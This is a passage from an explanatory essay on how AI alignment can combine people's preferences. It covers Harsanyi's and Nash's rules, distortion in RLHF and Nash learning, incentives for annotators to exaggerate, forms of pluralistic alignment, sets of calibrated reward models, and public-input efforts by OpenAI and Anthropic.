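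The product also depends on the zero point of each person's utility, which can't be inferred from comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under weak technical conditions, only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, ranks responses the same way for all utilities that fit the preference data. This excludes both Nash's product and the rule of favouring the worst off, unless something other than the comparisons fixes the zero points.

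### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Even the sum can't be determined if the data don't show who gave which answer. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person chooses y over z with probability σ(k × (u(y) − u(z))), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The number k measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With k = 10, someone whose utilities for two responses differ by 1 almost always picks the response they prefer, but someone whose utilities differ by 0.02 picks it only 55 percent of the time.

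Now suppose 1,100 people compare response A with one of many others. For 100 of them, A is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. For the other 1,000, A is worth 0 and everything else is worth 0.02. The 100 nearly always choose A, and about 450 of the 1,000 choose it by chance, so A wins half the time. The other responses also win half the time against one another. Nothing in the data therefore distinguishes A from the rest, even though its average utility is about 0.091, five times the 0.018 of every other response.

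Choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. With k = 10, a small utility gap moves the probability by 2.5 times the gap, while a gap of 1 moves it by only 0.5. A unit of utility therefore affects the data five times as much when it is spread over many weak preferences as when it is concentrated in one strong preference.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by dividing the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that a training method produces. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations, even with unlimited data. A method with a distortion of 5 can lose up to four-fifths of the achievable average utility. The table gives their bounds for large k.

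| Method | AI may give any response | AI must stay close to its earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | between about k and k²/4 | at least exponential in k, and sometimes unlimited |
| Nash learning | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about k/2 | about k/2 |

The proof for Nash learning uses the fact that its policy wins at least half the time against every policy the AI is allowed to use, including the one with the highest average utility. With k = 10, the Nash policy's win rate against that best policy exceeds one-half by at most about 2.5 times the Nash policy's average utility minus 0.5 times the best policy's. This excess can't be negative, so the best policy has at most five times the average utility of the Nash policy.

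Reward-model training does much worse when the AI must stay close to its earlier behaviour, because the responses people compared may not be the ones the AI can give. Suppose nearly everyone likes c best and a second, while a tiny minority likes only b. If almost all the comparisons involve c, the minority's strong preference can make b beat c slightly more often than a does, so the reward model ranks b above a. This is harmless if the AI can answer c. But if the earlier model almost never wrote c, training shifts the AI toward b, even though nearly everyone prefers a.

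These are worst cases. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-model training can be when the compared responses come from the earlier model. They also apply their results to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked model could in principle give users much less utility on average than one ranked below it.

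Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't necessarily help, because the same lower bound holds for any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head vote. If the 1,000 people's preference against A were slightly stronger, A would lose every vote and still have by far the highest average utility. So a developer who wants to maximize the sum must sometimes give people a response that would lose a majority vote against every alternative.

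The model also contains an interpersonal comparison. Because k is the same for everyone, it implies that people who answer more consistently have stronger preferences. But consistency may also depend on how tired, rushed or careful an annotator is.

### Asking for more than one comparison

Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish indifference from conflict. If indifferent people pick at random each time, their two answers match half the time. People with strong preferences give the same answer both times, whichever option they prefer.

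*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that if each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, one comparison per person is enough to find a response with the highest total utility, but not to learn how unequally the utility is spread. Two comparisons per person, or one in which people also rate how strongly they prefer their choice, reveal the whole distribution of preferences, so a developer could take inequality into account. The result for one comparison depends on this assumption about utility, since Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the ranking by average utility in general.

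They illustrate the difficulty with three equally common types of reader, who judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary wins about 50.3 percent of its comparisons with each of the others, so standard training ranks it first. Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity. Ranking it first is a mistake if the goal is to maximise the sum of utilities. But if 0 is the disagreement point, the medium summary also ranks first by the product of utilities. Its product is 1, while the other two each have a product of 0 because they give two types a utility of 0.

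A panel with one reader of each type can recover the sum. The method keeps only the comparisons on which all three readers agree. The odds that all of them choose short over medium, rather than medium over short, are

e^(0−1) × e^(4−1) × e^(0−1) = e¹,

or about 2.7 to 1. The exponent is the total utility of the short summary minus that of the medium one. The drawback is that the three readers agree on this pair only about 9 percent of the time, so the method throws away most of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of training the AI directly on such data must discard every disagreement if it is to find the best policy reliably. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which costs more training and storage.

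The researchers tested the panel method by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3-8B for three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. A reward model trained on anonymous answers ranked responses in the same order as the true average in 89.6 percent of test cases, compared with 93.9 percent for one trained on unanimous answers. The improvement is modest, and the researchers already knew each simulated user's type, which a developer would have to find out.

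Developers could also ask people to pick the best of three responses. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions, these choices reveal nearly everything about the population's preferences. Developers could use response times as well, since how long someone takes to choose can indicate how strong their preference is. This measure would be rough, because a quick answer may also come from a fast reader or a short text.

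### Training for a stated welfare function

Some training methods already optimize a welfare function the developer writes down. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys several, including one based on Nash bargaining and others that protect the worst-off group. It finds that these methods improve fairness, but the results depend strongly on the welfare function chosen.

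Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison of such objectives on human data in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They describe each option by a list of features and estimate from each person's choices how much that person values each feature. They then calculate how much utility an AI's decisions would give each person, compared with deciding every question by a coin toss. With utilities of this form, the AI affects total welfare only through its "impact", a list of numbers recording how much of each feature its choices deliver. Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities is then a linear optimization problem, and a developer can add limits on how much anyone may lose.

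The researchers applied this method to existing data on four kinds of decision:

- Kidney allocation: people chose between two patients, who differed in features such as life-years gained and years spent waiting.
- Food donation: 19 people involved with a food-rescue programme each made 45 choices about which recipient should get a donation.
- AI responses: 2,387 annotators compared responses from language models. The data come from a project covering five countries.
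- Trolley problems: people chose which of two groups of characters a vehicle should spare.

They compared the largest possible sum of utility with lottery voting, in which a random labeller decides each question. RLHF gives the same expected result as lottery voting if labellers always pick the response they prefer, each labeller provides an equal share of the labels on every question, and the AI gives each response as often as labellers chose it instead of always giving the more popular one.

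| Decision | Average lead of the majority | Welfare lost by the random labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| AI responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss grows as people disagree more, because the random labeller more often follows someone whose side has the smaller total utility. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good and disagreed about how much they mattered. In the other two datasets, they often also disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

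For AI responses, maximizing the sum also left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have, as did the random labeller and RLHF. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore add a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. Suppose one policy gives Ana 7 and Ben −4, measured relative to the coin toss, and another gives each of them 1. The first has the larger sum, 3 against 2. If Ben may not fall below 0, the AI maximizes the sum by using the first policy a fifth of the time and the second otherwise, which gives Ana 2.2 and Ben 0 on average.

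The same mixture maximizes a weighted sum if Ben's weight rises from 1 to 1.2, because both policies then score 2.2. In general, a policy chosen with a floor also maximizes some weighted sum, so setting a floor is an indirect way of choosing Harsanyi's weights. A floor can also greatly reduce total utility. In the data on AI responses, a small number of annotators accounted for most of the loss, and the others would have done better if those few had not taken part.

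The numbers depend on how well the fitted utilities describe people. The model predicted 87.8 percent of individual choices about kidneys but only 60.1 percent in the trolley problems, where guessing would be right half the time, so the 41.8 percent loss is the least certain figure in the table. A more flexible utility function predicted choices better on both measures only for kidneys, and using the simpler function there would lose about 1 percent of welfare. The study calculated which options would be chosen under different objectives on recorded questions, but did not train a new language model on each objective.

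### The incentive to exaggerate

A rule that adds up reported utilities rewards people for overstating them. Multiplying Ana's numbers for the three drinks by ten changes the group's choice from coffee to tea, her favourite. Scaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 prevents this lie but not others. On that scale, coffee wins with a total of 1.1 and gives Ana 0.2. If she claims to like coffee no better than milk, coffee's total falls to 0.9, and tea and milk tie at 1. A coin toss between them would give her an expected utility of 0.5.

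Changing the units of someone's utility doesn't change which outcome maximizes Nash's product, so people gain nothing by multiplying their reported utilities by ten. But they can gain by exaggerating how well they would do without an agreement. In the bargaining example with Ana and Ben, Ben's share rose from 66.7 to 83.3 when he could get 50 on his own. He would gain just as much if he falsely convinced the arbitrator that he could.

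Comparisons limit exaggeration but don't always prevent it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF rewards exaggeration when people's honest answers are noisy. Someone with a mild preference for cautious responses might honestly choose them 60 percent of the time, but would have more influence by choosing them every time. The incentive disappears if everyone already picks their preferred response every time, because the answers then don't show how strong anyone's preferences are.

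A developer therefore has to trade accuracy against honest feedback. The random labeller gives nobody a reason to lie, but it leads to the losses in the table. In theory these losses have no upper limit, because a few people may care intensely about something that a large majority weakly opposes. Paid annotators may have little reason to manipulate an AI, but a company or political movement that could supply feedback in bulk would have more. Cai and colleagues list several attempts to design rules that reward truthful reports.

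### Whose utilities, and with what weights

A sum of utilities can easily include the wrong people. In the kidney data, respondents judged which of two patients should get a kidney, so adding up their fitted utilities combines opinions about allocation rather than measuring what a kidney is worth to the patients, who have the most at stake. Harsanyi's theorem applies to either set of preferences, so a developer has to choose between them on other grounds.

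Standard training already assigns weights through the choice of annotators. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators come from a country with a tenth of the AI's users. If every annotator counts equally, that country has 80 percent of the influence. To match its share of users, each of those 80 would need a weight of 0.125 and each of the other 20 a weight of 4.5. But users may be the wrong group to match, since an AI that screens job applications affects people who never use it.

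Shirali and colleagues treat equal weights as the natural default and say that departures need strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer could instead estimate weights from someone's judgments. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) models a judge who compares policies by a weighted mean of people's utilities, with an exponent that determines the kind of mean. When the exponent is 1, the mean is an ordinary weighted average. As the exponent approaches 0, the ranking becomes that of Nash's product with unequal exponents. The paper estimates both the weights and the exponent from the judge's noisy comparisons. This makes the judge's standards explicit, but someone still has to choose the judge.

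### What counts as disagreement for an AI

Nash's product also requires a disagreement point, which is what people get if there is no agreement. Workers and employers can walk away from a wage negotiation, but users of an AI model don't usually negotiate with one another, so the developer has to choose this point. It could be a refusal to answer, the behaviour of the earlier model, or a world without the AI.

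Suppose one group of users wants direct answers and another wants cautious ones. A direct policy gives the groups utilities of (45, 20), a cautious policy gives them (25, 40), and a balanced policy gives them (35, 31). The earlier model was fairly direct, and the second group minds refusals less than the first. The table shows the product of the two groups' gains if the developer must pick a single policy and can't mix them.

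| Disagreement point | Direct | Cautious | Balanced | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: (0, 0) | 900 | 1,000 | 1,085 | balanced |
| Earlier model: (25, 5) | 300 | 0 | 260 | direct |
| Refusal: (5, 20) | 0 | 400 | 330 | cautious |

The equal-weight sum picks the balanced policy in every row. The product favours whichever group does better at the disagreement point. Using the earlier model as that point therefore passes on any advantage its training gave one group, and using refusal helps people who don't mind getting no answer. Using a world without the AI has a clearer justification if people could actually decline to use or allow it. But that baseline doesn't protect someone who can't avoid the AI's effects, and it is hard to estimate once people rely on the AI.

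Wojtowicz and colleagues use a coin toss as a convenient zero for measuring welfare. Choosing a different zero wouldn't change which policy has the largest sum, but it would change their floors, since a promise that nobody will do worse than a coin toss is different from a promise that nobody will do worse than before.

### Adding up extrapolated wishes

Harsanyi's theorem also comes up in debates about much more powerful AI. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that such an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Mennen argues in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* that the AI would have to maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities.

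Mennen assumes that the people and the AI all obey expected-utility theory, that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options, C and D, where everyone prefers C to D. These assumptions imply Pareto indifference, which means that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. To see why, suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. Everyone then prefers A mixed with a small chance of C to B mixed with the same chance of D, so the AI must too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the AI can't strictly prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it can't strictly prefer A to B either. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the people's utility functions.

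Mennen concludes that an AI with any other goal, such as one with an added term for equality, could make a choice that is worse for everyone. Commenters replied that the size of this risk matters, since such a case might never arise. Mennen answered that if it could arise, people would want to add an exception requiring the AI to take any option that is best for everyone. But the AI would then no longer obey expected-utility theory.

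Extrapolation would help with spurious unanimity, because the AI could estimate what people would want if they shared its more accurate probabilities, but it wouldn't determine the weights. Mennen replied to the worry that someone with enormous utilities could dominate the sum by saying that a small weight would solve the problem. This is true, but it doesn't settle how small the weight should be. The argument also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. If the AI instead served whoever existed at the time, people could gain influence by creating others who agreed with them.

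One commenter objected that people might reasonably demand to be no worse off than they would be without the AI. Suppose one agent gets a utility of 1 if most of the universe becomes paperclips, another gets 1 if most of it becomes staples, and each gets 0 otherwise. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30 percent chance of winning. If the AI makes paperclips, the second agent's expected utility falls from 0.3 to 0. A fair coin toss between paperclips and staples gives each agent 0.5, but an AI that maximizes a weighted sum can't strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes, as in Diamond's medicine case.

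Other commenters rejected the demand itself because it would also protect a kidnapper who would lose if the victim were released. The first commenter replied that people who can shut a project down have to expect some benefit from it, whether or not they deserve it. One proposal was to toss the coin before building the AI and give it the winner's utility function. Both agents could accept this in advance, and the AI would satisfy expected-utility theory. But the agents would have to agree on the odds themselves, and the AI would maximize only the winner's utility.

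## Whether AI for many people needs one combined preference

May's, Harsanyi's and Nash's theorems all give a single choice or ranking for the group. Neighbours who share a road need a single choice about it, but much of what an AI model does may not require one, because the model can answer each person differently.

If people care only about their own answers and the AI can give each person their favourite, nobody prefers any other arrangement, so majority rule, a sum with positive weights and the product of gains all select this one. The rules can give different results only when people also care what the AI says or does to others, or when it can't give everyone what they want.

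### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to serve people who disagree:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
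- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Overton pluralism suits advice, and steering suits customization. Matching a population is useful for simulating it, for example to test a survey, but it would be an odd way to give advice because, like lottery voting, it leaves the answer to chance.

A model can match the overall share of a population that chooses an option and still misrepresent every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures gets the overall share right, at 50 percent, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

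Developers can build these forms in several ways. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a large general model that works with a pool of smaller models, each trained on text from one community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to present several perspectives. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specify both a form of pluralism and the people whose views define success. Only four of the 29 study Overton pluralism, and none for a particular country or subgroup.

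### How well models represent different views

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on 60 questions with 1,208 people in the United States. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's response represented it. They also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group participants by view. A response covers a view if the people who hold it give the response an average rating of at least 4. For a question about gun control, the researchers found six views, so a response that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33.

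The eight models averaged 0.39. Counting a view as covered if any of them covers it raises the score only to 0.687. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better.

Covering many views turned out to be different from being neutral. Across seven of the models, people in another study tended to judge those that covered more views as more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but one is plausible, because a generic centrist answer can look neutral and still leave out most of what people think.

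Standard training seems to make the other two forms harder to achieve. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three families of small models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one test, the models had to predict the next item from a set of examples, such as one person's survey answers. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. It also made the models' outputs match the target distribution, usually of human responses, less closely in 20 of 21 comparisons.

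The researchers instead trained the untuned model on many answers from the same source, so that it learned their range rather than one best reply. Compared with the untuned model, this training improved the match in 10 of 21 cases, made no significant difference in 10 and worsened it in one. The resulting models were generally less capable at standard tasks than the instruction-tuned ones.

### A set of reward models

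RLHF loses disagreement when it fits a single reward model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces that model with a small weighted set of reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the models that score one response higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer that response. For the two answers about assisted dying, five equally weighted models would be enough, with three scoring the first answer higher and two scoring the second higher.

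A set of reward models can also represent a majority cycle, which a single reward model can't. In the earlier election with 100 voters, 55 percent prefer a to b, 60 percent prefer b to c, and 70 percent prefer c to a. Both sets of weights in the table reproduce these figures exactly.

| Reward model's ranking | Weight in set 1 | Weight in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 30% | 15% |
| a, c, b | 0% | 15% |
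| b, c, a | 30% | 45% |
| c, a, b | 25% | 25% |
| c, b, a | 15% | 0% |

Set 1 contains the voters' actual rankings, but a developer who sees only pairwise comparisons can't know that. If the developer trains one AI on each reward model and picks among the AIs at random, according to the models' weights, users would get c 40 percent of the time with set 1 and 25 percent with set 2. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell from pairwise data how many people rank each response first.

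They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but that a small set can come close, for a reason similar to why opinion polls work. If 25 randomly chosen people each supplied a complete reward function, the expected squared error for a pair of responses would be p(1 − p)/25, where p is the share of the population who prefer the first response. This is at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most 10 percentage points, however large the population is.

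Nobody can supply a complete reward function, so the researchers train the reward models one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. They tried this on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated preferences. Sets of two to four models matched the observed splits better than any single reward model could if it treated the response it scored higher in each pair as the unanimous choice. For a split of 60 to 40, such a model has a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16.

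A single Bradley–Terry reward model can also predict a 60 to 40 split, through the gap between its scores for the two responses. The advantage of the set is that each member has a consistent point of view, so a developer can train a separate AI on each one. Instead of training these AIs, the researchers had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed.

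Once the set exists, the developer can show users several answers, match each user to one member of the set, or draw a member at random. These options correspond to the three forms of pluralism, and the data don't determine which to use.

### Decisions that still need one answer

Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system has to choose an action. An AI that moderates a forum either removes a post or leaves it up for everyone. If the neighbours ask an AI to plan the road, it can describe six views, but it must still recommend one route or none. Ana and Ben could each have an assistant that argues for their side, but they would still need a way to settle the dispute.

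Limits on what the AI will do also apply to everyone. Sorensen and colleagues point out that each form of pluralism depends on such a limit, since someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives users may steer the model toward, or which population it should match. In the gun control example, about 5 percent of participants held a mixed view that accepted regulation but affirmed gun rights. A developer who required 10 percent support would leave that view out. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population. This guards against extreme behaviour, but it could also remove the view of a small minority.

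Defaults can favor some users in a way that is harder to notice. If the AI only sets out the arguments about assisted dying unless a user asks for a conclusion, the sixty annotators who prefer that get what they want automatically, while the other forty have to ask. Asking all users which they prefer would be more even-handed, but everyone would have to take an extra step. So people can disagree even about which form of pluralism the AI should use.

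### Objections to personalization

Personalization goes further than steering to a shared perspective by fitting the AI to each individual. People may then hear only what they already believe. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' open-ended answers with the claims people make in real discussions. It finds that models cover fewer of these claims once a user reveals their own belief. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward models small, partly to avoid echo chambers.

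Another problem is that a model may stereotype users if it guesses their opinions from the groups they belong to, such as their age group or nationality. People who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Learning from each person's own choices avoids this, but there are usually few to learn from.

Personalization also doesn't show that a system represents the public well. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model can predict one user's preferences accurately without covering the range of views in the population. These objections are strongest for contested questions. They give little reason to stop Ana from asking for shorter answers or for the strongest argument for a view she has chosen herself.

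### Whether preferences are the right input

All the methods so far start from people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject this starting point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values, and that some values may not fit on a common scale. Someone torn between relieving suffering and protecting life may be unable to say that one of the two answers about assisted dying is better, or that they are equally good. That person has no expected-utility numbers for Harsanyi's or Nash's rule to use.

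"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, rather than with one combined preference. The people with a stake in those norms would negotiate them. For example, a teacher should explain both sides of a dispute even to a student who would rather hear only one.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that following the user's intentions isn't enough, because developers must be able to justify an AI's behaviour to everyone it affects, including people with different beliefs about what is valuable. To treat people's claims fairly, they propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. Suppose Cal would enjoy having an AI spread rumours about Ana. A sum of utilities counts his enjoyment as a reason to spread them, even if Ana's loss outweighs it. Under principles from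 a fair process, he might have no claim to that enjoyment.

The obvious reply is that any such procedure still has to combine people's judgments somewhere. If Ana and Ben propose different norms for a medical assistant, they need a way to end their negotiation. Similarly, Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that training an AI on a written constitution still involves combining judgments about principles, and that someone has to resolve conflicts between them. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue against treating values as fixed or singular, but list how to combine them as an open problem of social choice. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that many machine learning systems already combine preferences without anyone examining the ethics of the method.

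The reply is right, but it doesn't show that we should combine preferences between responses. Combining principles instead can reduce the conflict, because people who disagree about assisted dying may agree that an AI shouldn't pressure anyone into a decision. But it can also just postpone the conflict, as when two people both endorse respect for autonomy but disagree about what it requires when a patient is depressed.

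### What developers do

In 2025, OpenAI sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible responses to prompts on which people's values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with the Spec and drafted changes where the two didn't match. It made the final decisions itself, adopting some of the changes and postponing or rejecting others.

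Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinions about them. Businesses and users can adjust many defaults within limits that Anthropic sets, but nobody can lift a short list of absolute prohibitions. The constitution also mentions the veil of ignorance, which is close to Harsanyi's impartial observer, as a helpful way to think about ethical questions, but it doesn't tell Claude to maximize a sum of utilities.

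Anthropic had earlier tried a more direct form of public input with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. In this 2023 trial, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The organisers used Polis, an online platform that measures consensus between opinion groups by multiplying together the estimated share of each group that agrees with a statement. If 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agree, the statement scores 0.38. A statement with 65 percent support in both groups scores 0.42, although it has less support overall if the groups are equally large.

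The measure resembles Nash's product, but it multiplies levels of support rather than gains in utility over a disagreement point. None of the three projects uses May's, Harsanyi's or Nash's axioms to justify its procedure. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that nobody had directly tested whether Collective Constitutional AI makes a model represent more viewpoints.

### Who chooses the axioms

If developers did rely on axioms, people would disagree about those too. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) study what happens when each person's position is an axiom. They describe a decision by its profile, the rule applied to that profile and the outcome. A person accepts the decision if it satisfies their axiom, which may concern any of these parts.

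Suppose a developer must decide whether an AI should answer a certain kind of question. Ana accepts any decision that matches what most people want. Ben accepts only the rule of always refusing, and Cal only the rule of always answering. The table shows who accepts the decision in each case.

| Rule | Most people want a refusal | Most people want an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | Ana and Ben | Ben |
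| Always answer | Cal | Ana and Cal |
| Majority rule | Ana | Ana |

No single rule is acceptable to the most people in both cases. If the developer waited for the votes and then applied whichever rule more people would accept, it would in effect be using majority rule, which Ben rejects. It would refuse when most people wanted a refusal. Telling Ben that it had followed his rule would mislead him, because it would have answered if the votes had gone the other way. Abramowitz and Mattei call the underlying problem the Decision-Evaluation Paradox, in which choosing every outcome by consulting an axiom can produce a rule whose decisions violate that axiom.

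The problem doesn't arise if everyone's axiom concerns only rules, or if everyone's concerns only which outcome fits which profile, because some rule then always satisfies as many people as possible. Schmidtlein and Endriss have proposed another method, voting by axioms, which still requires someone to choose an order for the axioms. It then uses the first axiom in that order that determines an outcome.

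People can therefore vote on axioms, but they need a rule for counting those votes. The goal of satisfying as many people as possible already gives everyone equal weight, so it assumes a form of anonymity before anyone has voted for it. A vote on whether to count people equally would need another counting rule. The regress has to stop at a procedure that people accept without another vote, or that someone has the power to impose. For today's AI models, the developer usually has that power, within the limits of the law.
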